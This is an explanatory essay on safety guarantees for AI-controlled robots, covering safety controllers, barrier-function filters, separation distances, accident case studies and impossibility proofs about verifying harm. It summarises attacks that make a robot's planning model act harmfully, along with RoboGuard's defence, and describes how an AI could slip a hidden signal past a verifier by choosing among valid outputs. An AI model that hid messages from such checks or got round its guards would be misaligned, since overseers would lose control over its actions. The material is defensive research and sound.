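Limits on force, speed and energy are most useful when the machine, its tool and its load are all harmless, as when a padded arm hands out folded towels. The same arm with a knife needs some other protection, such as a guard that encloses the blade. A food processor can chop carrots at full speed because nobody can reach the blade while it is turning. The arm could put carrots into a food processor instead of holding a knife. It would be less versatile, but its owner would have a much stronger guarantee against cuts.

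### Machines that have to be strong

Some machines can't do their work within the contact limits. A car is so much heavier than a person that μ is almost equal to the person's effective mass. If the force on the chest must not exceed 240 newtons, the formula gives a top speed of 0.24 metres per second, less than one kilometre per hour, which is too slow for a car to be useful. At useful speeds, a softer front can make injuries less severe but can't keep the impact within the contact limits.

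A robot that lifts hospital patients has to apply large forces to people on purpose. Holding up an 80-kilogram patient takes about 785 newtons, more than five times the limit for a trapped hand. The robot can spread this force over a wide, soft surface, but it must still be strong enough to exert it. ISO 10218-1 does not cover medical robots or any robot that lifts or carries people.

Humanoid robots can also fall over. If a 60-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, it releases about 470 joules, roughly 400 times the energy in the chest example. Limiting the strength of its arms would not protect a person it fell on. Cutting the power, which makes many machines safe, may cause a humanoid to collapse. Its maker could build it smaller and lighter, or give it a wheeled base that stays upright without power, but it might then be unable to climb stairs or carry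 heavy boxes.

ISO 10218-1 excludes consumer products and doesn't cover the hazards of a mobile robot with arms moving from place to place. In 2025 ISO's robotics committee was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance, including legged ones. Because the draft was for industrial robots, meeting the finished standard would not show that a humanoid is safe in a family kitchen.

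## Safety controllers that can override the AI

A patient-lifting robot or a car has to be powerful enough to injure someone. Its engineers can still add a safety controller that takes over from the AI before an injury happens. They then have to verify only the small, simple controller rather than the huge AI model.

### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha presented the best-known arrangement of this kind, Simplex, in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a doctoral dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

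*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved that the slow program always works but can't prove the same of the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any items. They then check whether the result is in order, since checking is much quicker than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

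Movements are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a single motor command is correct. Simplex asks instead whether the simple controller could still recover if the machine carried out the command. In the kitchen arm, this would work as follows, many times a second:

1. The AI model proposes a movement for the next fraction of a second.
2. A switch calculates where the arm would be at the end of that movement, and how fast it would be going.
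3. The switch checks whether the simple controller, which can only brake, could stop the arm from there before it reached anyone.
4. If so, the arm makes the movement. If not, the switch rejects it and the simple controller brakes.

The arm will stop in time even if the proposed movement is foolish or malicious. But the switch allows any mistake from which the arm can recover, so the arm may well throw the carrots on the floor.

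Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is simple and uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and the secondary controller has to be able to fly it.

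According to Sha, engineers have to verify three properties of such a system. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed could occur. The first property rules out a kitchen arm whose AI model can edit the safety controller's settings. The second matters because a correct intervention can come too late if the danger develops within milliseconds, as Li and colleagues note in their survey of vision-language-action models.

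*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to robot arms. Before each short step, the software adds a complete braking manoeuvre to the end of the step and checks the two together. If they pass, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The proof is by induction. The arm starts stationary, which counts as safe, and from then on it always has a way of stopping that the software has already checked.

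### How early the arm has to brake

The switch needs to know how close a person may come before the arm must stop. Svarny and colleagues give the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for this protective separation distance:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves before its brakes act, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

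Suppose the kitchen arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.2 metres before the brakes act and 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres while braking, or 0.45 metres in all. This takes 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 seconds, during which a person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres. The safety controller must therefore order a stop when the person is at least 1.57 metres away. If a hand can reach 10 centimetres past the sensor unnoticed and the position errors add up to 6 centimetres, the distance increases to 1.73 metres.

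Slowing the arm to half a metre per second reduces the 1.57 metres to 0.88. But even an arm that barely moves needs 0.32 metres, because the person covers that distance during the 0.2-second delay. An arm with this delay can't keep chopping when a hand is 0.3 metres away and be sure of stopping before the hand reaches it. Faster reactions help. Thumm and colleagues report that continuously tracking people lets a robot keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away. Any closer, and the robot has to move slowly enough for contact to be harmless, which isn't practical with a knife.

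The assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second is a walking pace. If a child ran at the arm at 3 metres per second from 1.57 metres away, they would collide after about 0.4 seconds, with the arm still moving at about 0.6 metres per second. The engineer could assume a running speed, but the required distance would then be 2.55 metres, so in a small kitchen the arm would stop whenever anyone came in.

### Control barrier functions

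A safety controller that uses a control barrier function can slow a robot arm or steer it around a person's hand, so it often doesn't need to stop the arm completely.

The engineer chooses a function h of the system's state x, such as the positions of the arm and the hand. The safe set contains every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. The safety controller then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

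where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. This means that h may fall no faster than a set rate, which shrinks as h approaches zero. A common choice is α(h) = kh for some constant k. If h starts at a positive value h₀, it can then never fall below h₀e^(−kt), so it stays positive.

Let h be the distance in metres between the blade and a hand, minus a margin of 0.1, and let k be 2 per second. When the hand is 0.5 metres away, h is 0.4 and the blade may approach it at up to 0.8 metres per second. At 0.15 metres, h is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1 metres per second. The safety controller picks the permitted command closest to the one the AI model proposed, so it slows the blade's movement towards the hand without changing its sideways movement.

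If the hand moves towards the blade at 0.5 metres per second when h is 0.05, the arm has to retreat at 0.4 metres per second. An arm with its elbow against a wall may be unable to do this, and then no command satisfies the condition. The filter formula in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes a slack variable, which lets the controller relax the condition when necessary. The robot then always receives a command, but the condition is no longer guaranteed to hold.

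The example also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. If its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second squared, h has to depend on its speed v. For a stationary hand at distance d, and ignoring delays, the engineer could use h = d − v²/(2b). If b is 2 and the arm is moving at 1 metre per second, h reaches zero 25 centimetres from the hand, which is the distance the arm needs to stop.

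### What is guaranteed

The guarantee for the kitchen arm that brakes at 1.57 metres plus the allowance is that the arm will be stationary before it touches anyone, if:

- it starts from a state in which it can still stop in time;
- the sensors report every person's position within the stated error and delay;
- nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second;
- the brakes slow the arm by at least 2 metres per second squared;
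- the safety controller runs on time and nothing interferes with it.

The AI model is not on this list, so its developer can replace it without affecting the proof, provided the arm, sensors and brakes stay the same. But the proof covers only contact with a moving arm and doesn't rule out burns, poisoning or a cut from a stationary blade.

### Filters for robots run by large models

The kitchen arm has exact coordinates for hardly any of its surroundings, so recent systems use AI to supply the safety controller with information. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to an existing vision-language-action model. A second AI model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the most important obstacle. Another program finds that obstacle in the camera image, and depth measurements give its shape. The software then encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and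 the robot's gripper in another. The filter uses the distance between the ellipsoids as h and adjusts any command that would bring them together too quickly. The filter's calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2 percent of each control cycle.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. In 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects in the robot's way, the share without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 percent when the gripper could move and turn freely. In a simpler version without turning, it rose from 18.7 to 77.9 percent.

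In the full version, the robot still hit something in 31.1 percent of episodes, although the theorem implies that it never should. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to perception errors. The system sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter also protected only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could hit things.

The filter increased the share of completed tasks from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles into its path. But on the longest tasks, the share fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. Hu and colleagues observed that a detour can take the arm into positions rare in the model's training, where it may behave erratically.

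Later work improves on these results. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier while the model is still generating its actions, and reports 82.81 percent collision avoidance on the same benchmark, which still leaves collisions in about one episode in six. Two papers from September 2026, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* and *VLPSA*, extend filtering to more of the robot's body.

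*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan rather than its individual movements. An engineer first writes general rules, such as not harming people. The robot keeps a map of nearby places and objects as it works. A language model reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step and writes specific requirements. This model never receives the user's instructions. It writes the requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "never enter region 3" or "stay out of the corridor until the door is open".

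A conventional program turns these requirements into a state machine that reads the plan one action at a time. If the machine ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan; otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with one that meets the requirements. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always meets the requirements, whatever the original plan was. They acknowledge that this guarantee is only as good as the requirements the language model wrote.

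Researchers tested RoboGuard by trying to make a robot's planning model act harmfully. The attack that worked best on the unprotected robot succeeded in 92.3 percent of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. The rate was 5.2 percent when the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal workings. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attempts succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it, though zero in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent.

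RoboGuard failed when its language model missed a requirement, for instance because it didn't recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, 4.3 percent of attempts got past RoboGuard, and this rose to 12.8 percent when the model had to write the requirements without reasoning first.

The guarantees of these systems therefore cover quite different things:

| System | What the proof guarantees | What must be trusted |
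|---|---|---|
| Thumm and colleagues' framework | The robot's energy on contact stays below set limits | Body tracking with a known error and delay, the assumed human speed, the robot's braking |
| AEGIS | The gripper never hits the chosen obstacle | The AI that chooses the obstacle, the cameras, the ellipsoids |
| RoboGuard | The plan meets the written requirements | The language model that writes them, the map, the robot's execution of the plan |

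AEGIS and RoboGuard each contain a small verified part, but that part depends on a large AI model that nobody has verified.

### A person the sensors miss

A safety controller can't keep a robot arm away from a hand it hasn't detected. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore distinguishes guards that need AI to perceive their surroundings from those that don't. A guard that keeps a drone within a certain area doesn't need AI, because conventional navigation equipment can locate the drone and steer it back. Many robots can work in a similar "virtual cage". But a guard for a self-driving car needs AI to recognise pedestrians, and engineers don't yet know how to give strong assurance that an AI system will do this.

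A safety controller may need to predict where a person is going as well as detect them. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The system then changed its classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never determined where she was going. A safety controller that used the same information would have had no predicted path to check.

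A simpler guard could ignore the labels and brake for any solid object close to the car's path. It would not need to tell a person from a bicycle, but it might also brake hard for a cardboard box, which is dangerous if another car is close behind. Simple guards also fail to prevent some kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections.

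The same trade-off between missed hands and needless stops applies to the kitchen arm. In their tests with a robot arm, Svarny and colleagues discarded the body-tracking program's detections with confidence below 0.6, because many of these were false alarms. They note that their system isn't safety-rated.

Engineers can add a second perception system that works differently from the first. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to help but doubt that anyone can show the two would fail independently. They suggest using the AI-based layers to make emergencies rare, with a conventional guard as the last resort. Sometimes it is easier to change the system's task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians in traffic.

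### A hot cup handed to a child

A barrier between the robot and people can't prevent a burn from a hot cup, because the robot has to come close to hand it over. The danger depends on how hot the drink is and who is taking it.

A barrier function can use measurements other than distance. With a thermometer in the gripper, an engineer could set h = 45 − T, where T is the temperature of the cup's surface in degrees Celsius, and forbid a handover whenever h is negative. This would need no AI and would protect adults too, although they would have to wait for their tea to cool. It would fail with an insulated cup, whose surface stays cool while the tea inside is hot enough to scald. A probe in the tea would solve that problem, but it wouldn't prevent the robot from handing cold milk to a child with a milk allergy.

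Someone has to anticipate each of these dangers and choose a separate measurement for it. RoboGuard's approach is more general, because a language model could derive "do not give the hot cup to the child" from a rule against harming people. But the map would have to record that the cup is hot and the person is a child. Ravichandran and colleagues add that temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on the details of how things move, which could matter if the cup tips over.

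Brunke and colleagues (cited in *Your Model Already Knows*, 2026) combine the two approaches, using barrier functions to enforce semantic constraints, which depend on what objects are as well as where they are. The barrier can enforce such a constraint reliably, but an AI model still has to get the meaning right. Current models are unreliable even at judging whether a robot has completed a simple handling task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of thirteen AI detectors scored 0.77 on one benchmark for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successful and failed attempts. Random guessing scores 0.5.

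### When stopping is dangerous

Simplex needs a state in which the machine can safely stay. Thumm and colleagues use a stationary arm as that state, which is reasonable if nobody is touching it. But an arm that has trapped somebody's hand may keep the hand trapped when it stops, so the safety controller also needs a way to release the hand.

Finding a safe state is harder for a car. In October 2023 a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her along underneath it.

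A separation rule for pedestrians assumes that they walk or run, but in the first part of the accident another car threw the pedestrian into the taxi's path. Braking may not be able to prevent such a collision. For example, a hypothetical car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 6 metres to stop. If somebody lands 2 metres ahead of it, even a perfect safety controller can only make the impact less severe.

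The second part is more troubling because the taxi had already stopped. Pulling over was the wrong response with a pedestrian under the car, although it is often sensible after a collision because a car left in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. A safety controller that checked the road ahead and the kerb could have approved the manoeuvre, because neither check would reveal the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any set of test cases would have included a pedestrian being thrown under the wheels, and use the accident to argue that several different perception systems might all fail in the same situation.

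An engineer could respond by requiring the car to stay where it is after any collision. This rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but after a minor bump on a fast road it would leave the passengers exposed to oncoming traffic. A stationary car can also endanger people it never touches. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with emergency responders.

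Alternatively, the controller could let the car pull over only if a sensor confirms that nobody is underneath. This would avoid many needless obstructions, but the collision might damage or block the sensor. The car would then have to stay still until a person had looked underneath. A remote operator could decide whether to move the car, but only if the cameras showed the space under it.

If a car has hit something and can't tell what or where it is, staying still seems the better default, because moving could crush or drag a person. But staying still would be wrong on a level crossing with a train approaching, so even a controller that only keeps the car stationary needs reliable information about its surroundings.

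## Why no program can test every program for harm

The theorem that writers most often cite against guarantees of safe AI shows that no test can determine in advance, for every program, whether running it will ever hurt anyone. Such a test would be more convenient than a safety controller, which has to recognise danger while the machine is running.

### Programs that never stop

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts to ten, while others run forever, such as one that prints "hello" over and over. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

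Suppose somebody has written a program, Halt, that correctly predicts whether any program will stop on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if Halt predicts that the program would stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it would run forever. When Contrary is given its own code, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt is wrong about at least one program.

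We can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but waiting can't confirm that it never will, because a program still running after a year could stop the next day.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. His theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the word "knife" appears in the code, which any computer can check. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that must stay within a limit on refunds. No analysis can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether an agent running it would exceed the limit.

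### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. Their subject was superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person, but the core of the proof covers any program:

1. Suppose there is a test, Harm, that takes any program and any input. It always finishes, and it correctly returns "true" if running the program on that input would harm people and "false" otherwise.
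2. Choose any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T would stop.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm that has two lines. The first runs T on I. The second runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
4. The first line harms nobody, because T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world.
5. HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
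6. Apply the test to HaltHarm. "True" means that T stops, and "false" means that it never does.
7. The test has now solved the halting problem for T and I, which could have been any program and input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the test can't exist.

For the kitchen arm, HarmHumans might swing the knife at head height, and T could be any long calculation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which works the same way with some other behaviour in place of harm.

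### What the proof assumes

The proof rules out a test that covers all programs, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Engineers can build a test if they give up any one of these requirements. For example, a test that doesn't always have to give an answer can run each program in a simulation and flag it if it does something forbidden. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that this method eventually catches every violation but can't clear every safe program, because a program that is still running might do something forbidden at the next step.

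If the test is allowed to make mistakes, Alfonseca and colleagues expect that its error rate can be very small but never zero. Those mistakes can all be rejections of safe programs. For example, a test that rejects every program never passes a harmful one, but it is no more useful than leaving the robot switched off.

To apply the theorem to a single AI system, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the system can run any program it receives as input. Predicting what the system will do with every possible input is then as hard as testing every program.

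Finally, the proof assumes that the AI has at least one operation that harms people. This is false for a robot whose motors are too weak to injure anyone and that has nothing dangerous within reach. HaltHarm then has no harmful operation to run on its second line. Every program is harmless on that robot, so a test that labels every program harmless is correct. The theorem also doesn't rule out safety controllers, because they block a dangerous movement when the AI orders it and don't have to predict whether it ever will.

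### Proofs about particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to the paper in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its main objection is that engineers don't need a test that works for every program, because they want to know whether the particular program they have written is safe. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to verify. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

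Engineers can also write a program with its proof in mind. The developers of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, wrote it mostly in C, a general-purpose language in which one could also write HaltHarm. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but doubt that it could work for a superintelligence that takes in the state of the world and can run any program. CSER answers that developers could build even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

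Franco and Gershenson point out in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) that current AI agents connect a language model to a general-purpose computer, on which the agent can run code it has written. Limiting the agent to a list of approved tools doesn't help if the list includes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because the agent can pass a harmful program to the interpreter as data.

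Franco and Gershenson extend the argument to a chatbot whose reader carries out its instructions. This is less convincing, because a person, unlike an interpreter, can refuse a harmful instruction. The kitchen arm's developer can avoid the problem by leaving out the interpreter, since the arm doesn't need to run code that its model has just written in order to chop carrots.

### Systems built from proven parts

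*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems so that they are certain to have a desired property from the start. The developer begins with a few parts that provably have the property and combines them only in a few ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

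Their clearest example is the property of always stopping. One layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed number of calculations and then stops, so a stack of a hundred layers also stops. A language model built from such layers always finishes calculating each token, but it keeps producing tokens until one marks the end, which may never happen. Developers therefore cap the number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly also needs a cap on the number of calls. With both caps, and time limits on its tools, even an agent based on a current model provably stops.

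Developers can't build a current model to be harmless in the same way, because it has no harmless parts to start from. A multiplication is neither harmful nor harmless, and the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts later. Somebody could in principle check the finished model's output for every possible input, but there are too many inputs to check in practice. Even a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels, with one bit per pixel, has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible versions, or more than 10³⁰⁸.

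Franco and Gershenson state that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, one robot might safely leave hot pans on a high shelf to cool. Another might hand people whatever is on that shelf, which is safe as long as nobody puts hot pans there. If the two robots share a kitchen, the second could hand someone a hot pan.

Melo and colleagues offer a more practical design, which works with any model that always stops. A separate "judge" function checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any it rejects with a default output that it accepts. Developers could do this with today's models, and the result would resemble the Simplex design. Every output would then pass the judge's check, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. Checking a blade's speed would be easy, but checking whether a soup is safe for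 every guest would be very hard.

### Computers with limited memory

Turing's proof concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If a program runs for longer than 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. If it has done nothing harmful by then, it never will. A perfect test is therefore possible in principle, because the test only has to run the program until the program stops or repeats itself.

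Checking every state a machine could be in would take far too long in practice. Melo and colleagues contrast 2⁸⁰ states, which they consider manageable, with 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ states a second would need two weeks to check 2⁸⁰. A machine with only a million bits of memory, too little to store most photographs, has 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

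A better test could be much faster on many programs, but not on all of them. Pérez-Acle constructs a time-limited program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. If the test finishes early enough to leave time for this, its prediction is wrong. A test that is always right must therefore spend nearly the whole time limit on such a program, so it is hardly faster than running the program in isolation and watching.

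Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion about agents with limited memory and running time. Deciding whether such an agent is safe is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that computers can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every such agent, even with full access to its code.

Both results concern the worst case, and somebody would have to deliberately design a program to defeat the test in Pérez-Acle's way. But the camera keeps supplying new input, so even a complete analysis of the kitchen arm's computer would not cover the kitchen, and a proof about injuries also needs a world model.

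### What a sound test has to reject

A test is sound if it never passes an unsafe program, provided its assumptions hold. The theorem implies that any sound test must reject some harmless programs or leave them without a verdict. Three short programs for the kitchen arm show why:

| Program | Is it harmful? | What a sound test can do |
|---|---|---|
| Print "I am not dangerous" and stop | No | Pass it |
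| Count upwards from 1, and swing the knife at the first number whose square is at least a million | Yes, when it reaches 1,000 | Reject it |
| Go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, and swing the knife at the first one that is not the sum of two primes | Nobody knows | Reject it or give no verdict |

The third program is adapted from Pérez-Acle. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, and they know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. If the conjecture is true, the program will never swing the knife, but a sound test can't pass it until somebody proves the conjecture.

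Such a proof would let engineers improve the test, but the improved test would still fail to certify other harmless programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program for any sound test. The program searches for evidence that the test would accept as proof of the program's safety, and swings the knife if it finds any. A sound test can't accept such evidence, because the program would then be harmful. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program is harmless but can't pass the test.

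Guaranteeing safety therefore means giving up some usefulness, although the theorem doesn't determine how much. People already accept this loss with the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run in the core of the Linux operating system. It admits only programs that it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones. In a simulation of 483,641 very short programs, Pérez-Acle's methods settled whether a program was safe in 98.2 percent of cases and were never wrong. On another set of miniature systems, a cruder rule that passed only systems with no forbidden operation admitted 71.9 percent of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. All of these programs and systems are tiny compared with an AI model, so the percentages can't be used to predict how much usefulness a robot would lose.

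Engineers can sometimes avoid the loss by changing the program. If they add a guard that blocks every command to swing the knife at head height, a sound test can pass the Goldbach program. If the conjecture is true, the guard never blocks a command, so the program does exactly what it did before.

A guard that blocks knife swings at head height works because the arm never needs to make them. The arm does need to slice, so a guard that blocked all slicing would make it useless. But a sound test that examines only the program, with no information about where people's hands will be, has to reject any program that makes the arm slice.

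### Broader claims of impossibility

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy makes the much wider claim that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "Safer AI". He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that developers can completely verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey such claims and the arguments behind them. Only some of them depend on Rice's theorem:

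| Claim | What is supposedly impossible | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontainability | Always recognising in advance that a superintelligence will harm people | Rice's theorem, through the proof of Alfonseca and colleagues |
| Unverifiability | Verifying all software and all intelligent agents | Rice's theorem |
| Unpredictability | Predicting exactly what a more intelligent system will do | An unstated definition of superhuman intelligence |
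| Unexplainability | Explaining some AI decisions both accurately and understandably | Other limits of logic, if an explanation has to be a proof |
| Uncontrollability | Staying safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence | Paradoxes about orders that refer to themselves |

Claims that depend on Rice's theorem also depend on its premises, so they don't rule out a proof about a particular system that its developers designed to be checked. Brcic and Yampolskiy's conclusion that results of this kind "deny 100%-guarantees for security" is therefore too broad.

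Safety often doesn't require exact prediction. If a mechanical stop keeps a robot arm from reaching people, nobody has to predict each of its movements. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves ask how much predictability would be enough.

The argument for uncontrollability relies on unusual orders, such as an order to disobey, which nobody can obey without disobeying it. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof applies equally to people, and even to a person's control over themselves. The proof shows that perfect obedience to every possible order is impossible, but it doesn't show that an AI system will injure someone.

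Young reports a proof that checking the meaning of one's own outputs is NP-complete, even in simplified versions of the task. This limit doesn't depend on the halting problem. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every large case. The physical limits Young proposes avoid this difficulty.

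## Mathematical guarantees about the physical world

Proving that a robotic kitchen arm's blade will never touch a hand requires a model of the physical world as well as the arm's program, because the brakes may be worn or the hand may move faster than expected.

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, for proofs of this wider kind. They want developers of the most dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they argue that tests alone can't provide enough evidence that developers have met them.

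### Checking each output against a model

The proposal combines a world model, a specification, and a verifier that checks the outcomes predicted by the world model against the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a published defence of the approach, explains that a powerful AI's outputs would have to pass through these three parts before they could affect the world.

In the kitchen, the AI model might propose a cutting movement with a proof that it is safe. The world model would describe every path that the arm, the carrot and the hand could take during the next second. If the proof showed that the blade stays clear of the hand on all these paths, the verifier would let the arm move.

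As with a safety controller, engineers don't have to verify the AI model itself, nor do they have to understand its proofs. Even a proof that is very hard to find is easy to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it.

A clever AI might still hide something harmful in an output that passes the check. For example, if a hundred movements meet the specification, the AI can send a signal by choosing among them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a second proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that solution or decline to answer, so it would control at most one bit of information. Few kitchen tasks have only one correct solution, but the essay also suggests a looser rule that limits how much choice the AI has.

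Each of the three parts can be weak or strong. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully checked | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, which an AI model interprets | Exact rules for a limited property, such as avoiding collisions | Everything people might want, in every situation |
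| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Engineers can mix these levels in one system. They might describe the arm's motors in great detail but assume only a maximum speed for the cook's hands.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who contributed to the 2024 proposal, had made stronger claims a year earlier in *Provably safe systems*. They argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They also expected such proofs to become feasible soon, because AI would help write them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan as beginning with sensors, memory and processors that each come with a proof based on physics and reliably reveal tampering. Engineers then combine these into larger systems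 whose proofs build on those of the parts.

The plan also includes replacing trained neural networks with ordinary programs that engineers can verify. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, doubts that the replacements would be competitive. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that they won't outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best. One of those tasks is recognising a hand in a camera image, which the kitchen arm must be able to do.

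### What engineers have proved so far

The best-known success is seL4, a verified operating-system core. Verifying its 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, according to Nora Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). Between 2012 and 2017 the American defence research agency DARPA used verified components, including seL4, in real vehicles. One was a helicopter that could carry a crew. Expert attackers failed to break into its verified flight-control software, which is good evidence that the proofs worked against hackers, but they didn't cover whether the helicopter would stay in the air if a rotor blade cracked.

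AI is making such proofs easier to produce. Ammann reports a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which AI models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very common program for compressing files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. File compression is easy to specify compared with cooking, however, and Ammann adds that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system is still hard.

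Proofs about neural networks are possible too, but the networks have been small. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a method called Reluplex and tested it on 45 networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "turn sharply left".

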